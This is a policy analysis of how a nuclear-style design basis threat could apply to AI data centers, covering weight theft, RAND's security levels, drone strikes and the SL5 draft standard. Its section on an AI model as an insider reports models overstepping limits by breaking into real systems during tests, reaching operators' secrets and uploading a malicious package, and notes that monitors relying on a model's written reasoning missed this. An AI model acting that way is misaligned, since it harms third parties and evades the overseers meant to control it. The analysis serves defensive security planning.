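The British arrangement therefore settles who supplies and oversees the armed response, but some attackers will still be too strong for it. For example, armed police cannot stop an airliner any more than private guards can. The arrangement also weakens one of the NRC's objections to a federal force, since police officers and company staff evidently manage to work on the same site in Britain. The NRC may still be right to worry about command in an emergency, because exercises can only partly test it.

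### An attacker with no flag

The enemy rule depends on who sent the attackers, which guards can't tell from the attackers' actions. If a dozen well-trained people attack a plant and no government admits to sending them, the guards can't wait for an intelligence agency to work out whether the attackers are enemies of the United States.

The 2007 rule avoids this problem by basing the licensee's duty on the attackers' abilities, regardless of their identity, sponsorship or nationality. The licensee must be able to stop attackers whose abilities fall within the DBT, even if a foreign government trained them, but need not be able to defeat attackers whose abilities exceed it, even if they are criminals with no political backing. The NRC stresses that "beyond-DBT" and "enemy of the state" are different concepts. The NRC can also strengthen the DBT attacker without necessarily conflicting with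 50.13.

This is a sensible way to instruct guards, but an attacker's identity still affects what goes into the DBT, because NRC staff screen out capabilities more typical of a foreign military than of terrorists. If a government secretly gave a terrorist group a military weapon, the plant could face an attack that the NRC had left out of the DBT because militaries usually carry out such attacks. The regular threat reviews might catch the change if intelligence agencies noticed the transfer in time.

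The attacker's identity may matter again after an attack. As the D.C. Circuit explained in 1968, the federal scheme for compensating the public after reactor accidents excluded claims arising from an act of war. But a congressional committee expected it to cover sabotage that could be shown not to be an act of war. Victims of an unclaimed attack could therefore have faced a long dispute over who was behind it.

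### Drones

Excluding air attack made more sense when aircraft were scarce and expensive. The Ninth Circuit noted that there are far fewer airplanes than trucks or boats, that the government regulates airplanes much more closely, and that federal agencies monitor the airspace. These points don't apply well to small drones, which people can buy cheaply and launch from almost anywhere, and which airport screening and reinforced cockpit doors don't stop.

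The majority's other argument applies partly to drones. As with an airliner, there is no crew on board for the guards to fight, and shooting at a drone in the air may endanger the neighbours. But its operator may be on the ground nearby, where guards or police could look for them. Some drones are also small enough that physical screens might help, so Thomas's question about barriers is relevant again.

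The IAEA advises states to consider attacks from a distance, such as those using drones, missiles or directed energy weapons. All three can bypass the fence, but a criminal can buy a drone and would have great trouble buying a missile. If a rule assigned all three to the military, licensees would have no duty to prepare for drones, which they are the most likely to face.

Britain's Civil Nuclear Police Authority already lists drones among the new challenges in defending its sites, and its three-year plan includes measures against them. An American regulator could take a similar approach by including small drones in the DBT. It could leave out larger aircraft, so that guards would not have to defend against an air force.

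The private-force limit is even harder to apply to hacking. The DBT includes "a cyber attack" without specifying who launches it, while section 50.13 exempts licensees from having to take measures specifically against sabotage by a foreign government. The NRC describes what private guards can reasonably handle in terms of weapons and tactics, which gives little help in deciding how skilled a hacker a plant must keep out.

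## What a threat statement for an AI cluster would say

A regulator that wanted a threat statement for AI clusters could copy the structure of the NRC's rule. It would have to write the part on hackers almost from scratch, since the public DBT covers them in only three words. The statement would start with the four losses to prevent: theft of the model weights, sabotage, tampering with a model, and seizure of computing capacity.

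### Target sets for each loss

The nuclear idea of a target set also works for an AI cluster if "loss" covers things the attacker obtains, such as an encryption key. Some illustrative examples:

| Loss to prevent | Examples of target sets |
|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Unencrypted weights and a way out; encrypted weights, their key and a way out; a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) and a way out |
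| Sabotage | The power supply and its backup; the cooling plant and its backup; the management network |
| Tampering | The training data and the records that would reveal a change; a checkpoint and the same records |
| Seizure of computing capacity | The software that assigns work to the chips and the monitoring that would reveal unauthorised work |

Every target set for theft includes a way out of the facility. An operator that controls all the exits, including the loading dock as well as the network cables, can therefore still stop a thief who has found an unencrypted copy.

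Checkpoints are easy to overlook. A long training run needs them to recover from failures, but each one is also a portable copy of the model, as FAI notes. A company might encrypt the finished weights but leave last week's checkpoint on a less secure server.

Administrators restart and update servers through the management network, which is much like the switchboard in the two-pump reactor. FAI warns that a compromise of this network can spread across the whole cluster. An intruder who controlled the network could probably damage equipment, alter a model or take over the chips, so it deserves some of the strongest protection on the site.

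Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST divides an AI data center into zones for computing, data storage, access and management. An analyst could search each zone for target sets but would miss most of the ones for sabotage, because the draft leaves power, cooling, the perimeter, suppliers and staff to separate work.

Attackers can also imitate a model without entering the site, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. A threat statement for a building can't do much to prevent this, so the developer would have to watch how customers use the model.

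### RAND's five classes of attacker

The obvious starting point for describing the hackers is RAND's report on securing model weights (2024), which sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity". Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
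| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access, or an insider with few resources but significant access | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
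| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

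The classes describe operations rather than groups, so the same criminal gang may count as OC2 when it attacks at random and as OC3 when it spends months on one company. Insiders share a class with criminal syndicates because RAND thinks defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They include software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, tampered supplies and armed break-ins. The experts RAND consulted judged that eight of the vectors were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers and much less about OC4 and OC5.

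Each class has a matching security level:

| Level | What the system should withstand | Some of the measures RAND suggests |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Likely stops most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
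| SL3 | Likely stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Tightly restricted access to weights, an insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | Stored weights on a network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

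RAND defines SL5, the top level of its scale, less confidently than the lower levels, requiring only a plausible claim of protection. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable with existing technology.

### How others have used the levels since 2024

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes of attacker to the techniques behind a model. It lists 44 attack vectors, including six new ones added because people can give away a technique in conversation. A company might choose security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques.

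Others have concentrated on SL5, the top level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes an SL5 design for sites that run finished models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. IFP has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5, and the SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard for that level.

The resources listed in RAND's definitions may be more out of date than the ranking. RAND measures an operation in people, weeks and dollars, and AI models can now do some of the people's work. But each class covers operations "comparable to" the stated team, so an amateur whose AI tools can do the work of ten professionals belongs in OC3. A regulator could keep the definitions, but would have to regularly reassess who can mount an OC3 operation.

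### How a security level resembles a DBT

Like a DBT, a security level defines adequate protection in terms of the attacker it has to stop. The most obvious difference is that no law requires a company to meet a security level. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and doesn't say which level any model needs.

A company also does not have to pass a test. The lists include testing by hired attackers, with an elite outside team from SL3 up, but the company chooses the team and decides what to do about the results. RAND admits that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial.

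RAND's levels also cover only theft of the weights, so a site could reach SL4 and still have a power supply that one person could disable. Although armed break-ins and military takeovers are among RAND's 38 attack vectors, RAND doesn't mention guns or vehicles when it defines the classes of attacker. A threat statement for AI could take its description of an armed attacker from the NRC's public rule and its description of a hacker from RAND.

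The promised protection differs too. The NRC's rules ask for "high assurance", whereas most of RAND's levels would "likely" stop an attack. RAND scores the feasibility of each vector for a single operation, and warns that the chance of some success rises with the number of attempts. Suppose a site stops 95 percent of OC4 operations and faces 20 of them over several years. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

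1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Twenty is an invented number, but RAND believes the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 such operations a year across all their targets. A regulator would have to specify both the number and the strength of the attempts a site should survive.

### What past incidents support

NRC staff ask who has used a capability, and where, before they recommend adding it to the DBT. For AI facilities, the answers to those questions are uneven.

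The evidence is strongest for the insider threat. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole thousands of pages about the company's AI technology and meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government, partly by helping to develop an AI supercomputer. Although Ding took documents rather than model weights, the case shows that one employee can cause a serious loss without any outside force.

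Remote hackers have broken into some of the world's best-defended organisations. RAND's examples include US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. IAPS recounts that OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. AI also helps attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) cites AI companies' findings that state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cyber operations among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

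Physical attacks on data centers were mostly hypothetical when RAND wrote its report. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's account of structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from fighting the fires. The sites had guards, fences and alarms, but those are meant to protect against intruders, not drones.

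The outages were local, and most customers could move their work to other regions. But by September, the company had concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the facilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A developer that kept its only checkpoints at one site could lose a whole training run the same way.

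In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports that the third was in Vladimir. The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on American-designed chips that Russia can't easily replace. Two of the sites ran both AI and everyday cloud services, and the strikes interrupted email, payments and navigation across the country.

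These strikes show that power and fire protection are weak points, and that armed forces consider data centers worth attacking. They were acts of war by states, so they don't show that a criminal with a shop-bought drone could do similar damage. An American regulator would probably leave defense against strikes by states to the military, as the NRC does with airliners and missiles.

The case for including armed intruders on the ground is weaker and relies mostly on analogy. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible physical attacks are. Including a small armed group still seems reasonable, because a site needs locks, searches and some guards to stop covert intruders anyway.

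The best recent example of a threat through suppliers was an accident. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 mistakenly had internet access during a test and uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most users of the programming language Python install software from. Fifteen real systems installed it, according to Anthropic. Tampering with hardware is harder. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought it was mostly beyond OC1 and OC2, because it requires physical access or contacts in manufacturing.

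No AI company appears to have confirmed that an outside attacker stole the weights of one of its leading models. RAND knew of one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model among the best of its time. It cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral, and neither leak is known to have involved a break-in at a data center. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence of safety, because stealing a copy leaves the original in place and so may go unnoticed. Several national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about had never become public.

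### An AI model as an insider

The last attacker, an AI model that acts against the company running it, has no nuclear counterpart. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide the evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task.

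The models in these incidents attacked third parties, not their operators. OpenAI had a case that summer that was closer to an attack on the operator. Its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its servers, but they also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

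A threat statement could treat such a model as an active insider. The model already has authorised access, and fences don't affect it. The NRC defines attackers by what they can do, so a regulator that did the same wouldn't have to settle whether a model "wants" anything.

The usual insider defences need changes when the insider is an AI model. Testing before release takes the place of vetting, but it did not warn Anthropic of misbehaviour this severe. A second system that monitors the first takes the place of the two-person rule. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the worst incident because they relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the targets as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen did better. Human colleagues can also be too trusting, but a regulator could require at least one monitor that judges a model only by its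 actions, not its explanations.

### An illustrative threat statement

The author wrote the example below and invented its figures, except those for OC3's resources. No regulator has issued or endorsed it.

**Losses.** The operator of a frontier compute facility must prevent, with high assurance:

- the removal of a usable copy of protected weights
- damage that would stop the facility for more than 30 days
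- any undetected change to a model, its checkpoints or its training data
- unauthorised use of more than 1 percent of the chips for more than an hour

**Attackers.** The operator must assume that the attackers know the site's layout and defences.

| Attacker | Numbers and resources | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | One active, one passive | The active insider has the access that comes with any one job, including system administrator |
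| Intruders | Up to five people, in one or two groups | Stealth, deception or force, with hand-held automatic weapons, explosives and one vehicle |
| Drones | Up to four, of types on sale to the public | Cameras, radio equipment or small explosive charges |
| Remote hackers | OC3: ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Software flaws unknown to the vendor; able to shrink stolen weights eightfold and to stay undetected for 90 days |
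| Supplier | One supplier of hardware, software or maintenance | Tampers with goods before delivery, or misuses access to the site |
| AI model | Any model running at the site, in many copies at once | All the access the operator has given it; may mislead the people and software monitoring it |

**Combinations.** Any two of these attackers may work together.

**Exclusions.** The operator need not defeat missiles, military drones or aircraft. It need not defeat OC4 or OC5 operations unless the regulator adds them.

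**Review.** The regulator reassesses the statement every six months, and immediately after any incident that casts doubt on it.

The thresholds for sabotage and seizure are somewhat arbitrary. The NRC can use radiation doses it already applies in licensing, but nobody has agreed on how long an AI cluster can be out of action before the public suffers. It may be months for some sites and minutes for one that runs hospital software.

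The statement assumes only one active insider because two could get around a two-person rule by approving each other's actions. It sets the remote hackers at OC3, the strongest class made up mainly of non-government attackers. Adding OC4 would require a private company to stop an intelligence agency.

A real regulator would probably move most of the numbers into an unpublished annex, as the NRC does. The regulator might keep the size of the armed group secret but publish more about the hackers, whose resources RAND has already described publicly.

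### How long a theft would take

A threat statement describes attackers and leaves the defences to the operator. The size of the weights allows the operator to turn one line of it into an engineering requirement. The time needed to copy a model over a network is:

time = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bits per second

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes 4.4 hours.

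| Speed of the outgoing link | Full file (2 TB) | File shrunk eightfold (0.25 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 23 days |

Shrinking the file eightfold means storing each parameter in 2 bits instead of 16. This would probably make the stolen model somewhat worse, but a thief may accept that.

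A slow link is a barrier, and like the nuclear plant's barriers, it is useful only if someone notices the attacker in time. In the illustrative statement, the hackers can stay undetected for 90 days and compress the file. For even the compressed file to take 90 days to send, the operator has to limit outgoing traffic to about 0.26 megabits per second across all links combined, since the hackers could use several at once.

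Such a link would carry about 5,000 words of plain text a second, enough for roughly a hundred users receiving 50 words a second each, so it could never support a public chatbot. A site that only trains models might manage, but sending out its finished model over the link would take 720 days. Staff would have to carry the model out on encrypted drives or open a faster link under supervision, and a patient attacker might wait for that moment.

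These figures may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some called the limits an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both could be right about different sites, since the limits look practical for training and storage but much less so for a data center that serves millions of people.

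The 90 days is also a guess, and it would be too short for a state. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed inside critical American networks for months or years. The operator would have to recognise such a group's theft in progress, perhaps by inspecting what leaves the site, because any tolerable speed limit would still let the theft finish in that time.

A stolen drive bypasses the limit. Two terabytes fits on one drive, which an insider could carry through the gate in a few minutes. The operator therefore needs to search people and equipment on the way out, and to keep the encryption keys away from the drives so that a thief would have to steal both.

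### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Copying weights, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves no gap in an inventory. This is only a limited objection to a DBT, whose purpose is to stop attackers before they leave. The operator can also keep a register of authorised copies and restrict where they are stored, as RAND advises from SL2 upward. These measures would reveal a stray copy inside the company, but not one outside it. An AI regulator could therefore see years of apparent success and still not know whether the rule had worked, so it would have to rely more on tests than a nuclear regulator, which can be fairly sure that thieves have not emptied a vault.

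A second objection is that the harm from a theft falls far from the site. People who live near a reactor have good reason to demand strong security, and local police to help, but stolen weights might do their damage on another continent. So might a stolen bomb, and the NRC has a separate, stricter DBT for the theft of bomb material. Distance arguably strengthens the case for a public rule, since IAPS expects companies to spend too little on security because others bear part of the harm from a breach.

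A rule for individual sites has a weakness, because a developer may run copies of the same model in many data centers and a thief needs only the least secure one. Every site with a usable copy of the weights should therefore have to meet the same threat statement for theft. The sabotage part could still vary by site, since losing one of twenty sites is less serious than losing the only one.

Model weights also lose value quickly, unlike plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued and chip prices stayed the same, matching a model that took $1 billion of computing to train would cost about $125 million two years later, so a thief who stole the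 weights then would save much less. Protecting an old model as strictly as a new one would waste money, and once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding its own copies against theft achieves nothing.

A regulator could handle this by attaching the requirement to specific models and letting it lapse when something equally capable is freely available. It shouldn't let the requirement lapse just because a better model exists, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so.

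A data center will probably house several generations of models, and IAPS points out that security is simpler and cheaper to build in at the start than to add later. The operator should therefore design the walls, power supply and network for the strongest attacker it expects the site to face over its lifetime, even if the first model trained there doesn't need that much protection.

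## Whether state-level attackers can be included

The illustrative threat statement excludes OC4 and OC5, RAND's two strongest classes of attacker, which consist mainly of state operations. This makes it a requirement that a private company can meet, but it leaves out the attackers that writers on AI security fear most. Nuclear law offers little help with including them, because the enemy rule and the private-force limit largely excuse licensees from planning for attacks by states. If a regulator copied both limits for AI, its standard could be strict about criminals without covering intelligence services at all.

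The limits suit reactors fairly well, because a government that wanted to destroy a reactor could bomb it, and stopping bombers is the job of the armed forces. A government that wants model weights is more likely to use hackers or recruit an employee, and an air force can't stop either. A licensee's obligations should therefore depend on what the attacking state is trying to do.

### Espionage, covert sabotage and open attack

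Espionage means copying the weights or other secrets without damaging the site. States do this in peacetime and hope that nobody notices. The operator controls most of what could stop them, including the network exits, the encryption keys and the choice of staff. The government can warn a company or prosecute a spy afterwards, but it can't easily stop a hacker from reaching a server. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that the United States relies too much on prosecuting spies afterwards. He cites a former FBI director who said the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, and objects that such work catches spies who are already inside.

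Covert sabotage means damaging a site or corrupting a model while hiding who did it. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are already positioning themselves on critical infrastructure networks for future attacks. Data centers are exposed because they depend on control systems that an intruder could manipulate. An attacker could also corrupt a model by poisoning its training data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that researchers have found the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so a bigger model is not much harder to poison.

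An operator can be responsible for only part of the defense against covert sabotage. It can isolate its cooling controls and check its data, but it knows little about what happened to a component in a foreign factory. It also may not be able to tell a saboteur from a spy, since a hacker who breaks in to copy files could later use the same access to destroy them.

Open military attack is the simplest of the three to assign. In July 2026, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). By September, damage to several parts of Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had effectively taken it offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). No company can lawfully run its own missile defence, so the government has to be responsible for stopping such attacks.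 The operator can still limit the loss by keeping checkpoints at a second site, much as nuclear plants plan for the fires after an aircraft crash.

Keeping a backup makes espionage easier, because each extra copy gives a spy another place to look. Encrypting the backup and keeping its key elsewhere would reduce that risk, but the operator then has to make sure a missile can't destroy the only key.

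### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed attempt to include states is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a voluntary standard whose draft version 0.1 is dated March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues assume an OC5 attacker, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want to protect the most capable models, the research behind them, and the models' input and output data.

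The draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. Most of that company's value would come from what its models do internally, so it could tolerate restrictions that would ruin a public chatbot.

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It may link several buildings, but each link between sites needs two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The network contains weight enclaves, which hold the systems that use the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may develop code interactively there. AI models can run their own research experiments, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves.

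A hardware-enforced outbound cap limits how fast data can leave an enclave, following the same reasoning as the earlier copying-time calculation. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure and leave each company to set its own. They suggest ways to stay under the cap, such as removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. These restrictions could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, although Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff might carry updates between sites once a day.

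The buildings follow a suitable subset of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, generally without windows, and people enter through a chamber with interlocking doors. Wireless devices are forbidden. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, from which a nearby spy could recover information. Racks in the enclaves need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Ordinary data centers have no comparable shielding, and FAI found that current standards rarely recommend enough of it outside classified sites.

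AI chips must protect the model weights even when an attacker controls the chips' server. Each chip must keep its own keys, stop the server from reading its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, refuse to run unsigned code, and resist or detect physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and Nvidia does not design them to withstand physical attack. Manufacturers have to build these features in before production, so AI companies must ask for them years in advance.

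The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. It repeats background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above must also give notice of travel. Only staff at the fifth level may enter the secure areas without an escort. Two of them must be present at all times, and at least one must take part in any operation on the weights.

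The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, gave a target of three years in her May 2025 talk *Security*, so the date has slipped only slightly, if at all.

### What the draft leaves unsolved

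The most important open question is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels of vetting as the closest a private company can feasibly come to government clearances. Applicants fill in a form modelled on the government's, but the company may check it only against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. It can find out about debts and convictions, but presumably not whether an intelligence agency has seen the applicant meeting a foreign spy. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information, or new legal powers.

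Making the government responsible for defending against state-level attackers wouldn't solve everything. In *Security*, Thiergart called American clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry and noted that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Some of them may be impossible to replace. Requiring ordinary clearances could therefore remove people a company needs, including some who would help protect it.

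The draft's authors list other gaps:

- Nobody has a reliable way to detect poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker.
- Long-distance links may be impossible to secure against a state, even with two encryption devices.
- Suitable chips may not be available in time.
- California and Illinois have privacy laws that may restrict the monitoring of staff.
- The company's own security chief certifies the building, which may provide less assurance than government accreditation.

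The draft also treats a misaligned AI model as an insider threat but leaves specific measures against it to a later version. Its list of attack methods covers insiders, suppliers, physical intrusion and hacking, but not missiles or drones. So even this standard, which assumes the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, addresses only espionage and covert sabotage and leaves defense against overt attack to others.

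Officials are at least considering the draft. The agenda for NIST's July workshop lists presentations on the draft, on an SL3 standard from RAND, and on a framework from NIST's own AI center (NIST, 2026). None of these is a legal requirement. NIST accepted comments on its separate security analysis, by Guo and Tomlinson, until 25 September.

### Whether a private company can keep out a state

AI companies started far from SL5. The 2024 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* judged that none yet met SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most of the leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that perhaps a few were working on parts of SL4. Both are outsiders' estimates rather than audits, and companies may have improved considerably since.

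Those who want the strictest security tend to be the most doubtful that companies can provide it. Arnold calls it "a recipe for failure" to ask commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state, and proposes more government involvement. Under this proposal, low-risk models would stay unregulated, while the riskiest would need government-audited data centers, federal vetting of staff, and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, similarly argue that Washington should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* makes the more modest claim that companies may need help from intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5.

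Government help would not guarantee security either, because foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems, as IAPS points out. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that even a national AI project might contain hidden Chinese back doors if it were built from existing components, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Arnold reports that the research firm Gladstone AI found that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data center. If so, operators could remove some serious weaknesses long before they reach SL5.

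Thiergart thinks companies can at least make attacks much more expensive, but they would get no credit for this under a pass-or-fail standard. A site that raises the cost of stealing its weights from $5 million to $500 million is far safer, yet it would still fail a standard that assumes an attacker with a $1 billion budget.

Others worry about the cost of the security itself. No public estimate for SL5 appears to exist, and IAPS has asked the government and industry to run a small pilot to find out how feasible and expensive advanced measures are. Shielded buildings may not be the largest expense. FAI notes that containing an intruder can mean losing computing time. For example, a hypothetical $20 billion cluster that lasts five years loses $4 billion of its value a year. If security rules left a tenth of it idle, the waste would be $400 million a year.

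Delay could matter even more to companies in a race. Thiergart expects that dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. She suggests rewarding companies that reach a high security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. These rewards would offset some of the expense but would do little for a company whose researchers had left for a less secure competitor. A rule covering every developer would deal with that problem within one country but not between countries.

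### The argument that rivals will sabotage AI projects

A more unusual objection is that defending AI projects against states could be dangerous. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues consider superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument has three steps:

1. A state that had superintelligence to itself could dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger them all.
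2. Rival states would therefore rather disable such a project than wait for it to succeed.
3. They could do so fairly easily, beginning with espionage and covert sabotage and moving up to physical attack if necessary.

Any state that tried to get far ahead would then expect sabotage, which might deter it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

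*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the deterrence strategy, argues that strong security is both very hard to achieve and provocative. It says that the largest data centers give off too much heat to be put underground easily, and that defending them soon would slow down the company that tried. It also advises states not to harden AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because a project that hid behind heavy defenses and refused to negotiate would confirm its rivals' worst suspicions.

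Delaney argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that someone who prefers mutual sabotage to a race might advise American companies not to pursue SL5. Other countries could then see what the companies were doing and stop it by hacking, so they would be less tempted to use missiles. A DBT that included states would prevent this monitoring and sabotage.

Critics dispute most of the steps. Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he also expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no clear moment at which to attack. Two nervous governments watching for that moment could easily start a war by mistake. Mazarr wants them to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and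 to hide, disperse, harden and actively defend their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is another critique. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive lead when the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that self-improving AI systems could turn a small lead into a large one.

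Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets applies more to missile strikes than to hacking, and a saboteur may not need to hit that many, because the most advanced training depends on a few enormous sites. One of them, Project Rainier in Indiana, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security, and using that much power makes it hard to hide. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the United Arab Emirates is nonetheless considering underground data centers after the Iranian strikes.

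Delaney also estimates how likely the sabotage scenario is. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

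The product of all the figures is the chance that deterrence works as the theory predicts. The first two figures matter more to someone writing a threat statement, because their product, 42 percent, is the chance of serious sabotage whether or not the United States backs down afterwards. The inputs are one person's rough guesses, but even a much lower chance of sabotage would be a poor reason to leave states out of the statement.

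The sabotage argument also doesn't justify weak protection against theft. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weights away from terrorists, and a network open enough for Chinese agencies to watch is probably open to others too. If rivals need to know what is happening at a site, they could find out with less risk through agreed inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja also favour such measures. The sabotage argument is most persuasive against a secretive, heavily fortified project that appears to seek a monopoly, and much less persuasive against ordinary locks, vetting and isolated networks.

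### Three ways to write the rule

A regulator could include all of state attackers' capabilities in the design basis threat, include only some of them, or exclude state attackers and give the government a written duty to deal with them. No regulator has proposed any of these options for AI facilities.

| Design | What the licensee owes | What the government supplies | How an inquiry judges a breach |
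|---|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | A defence against any state operation, including OC5 | Intelligence and vetting, but only as assistance | The licensee has failed if the attack succeeded |
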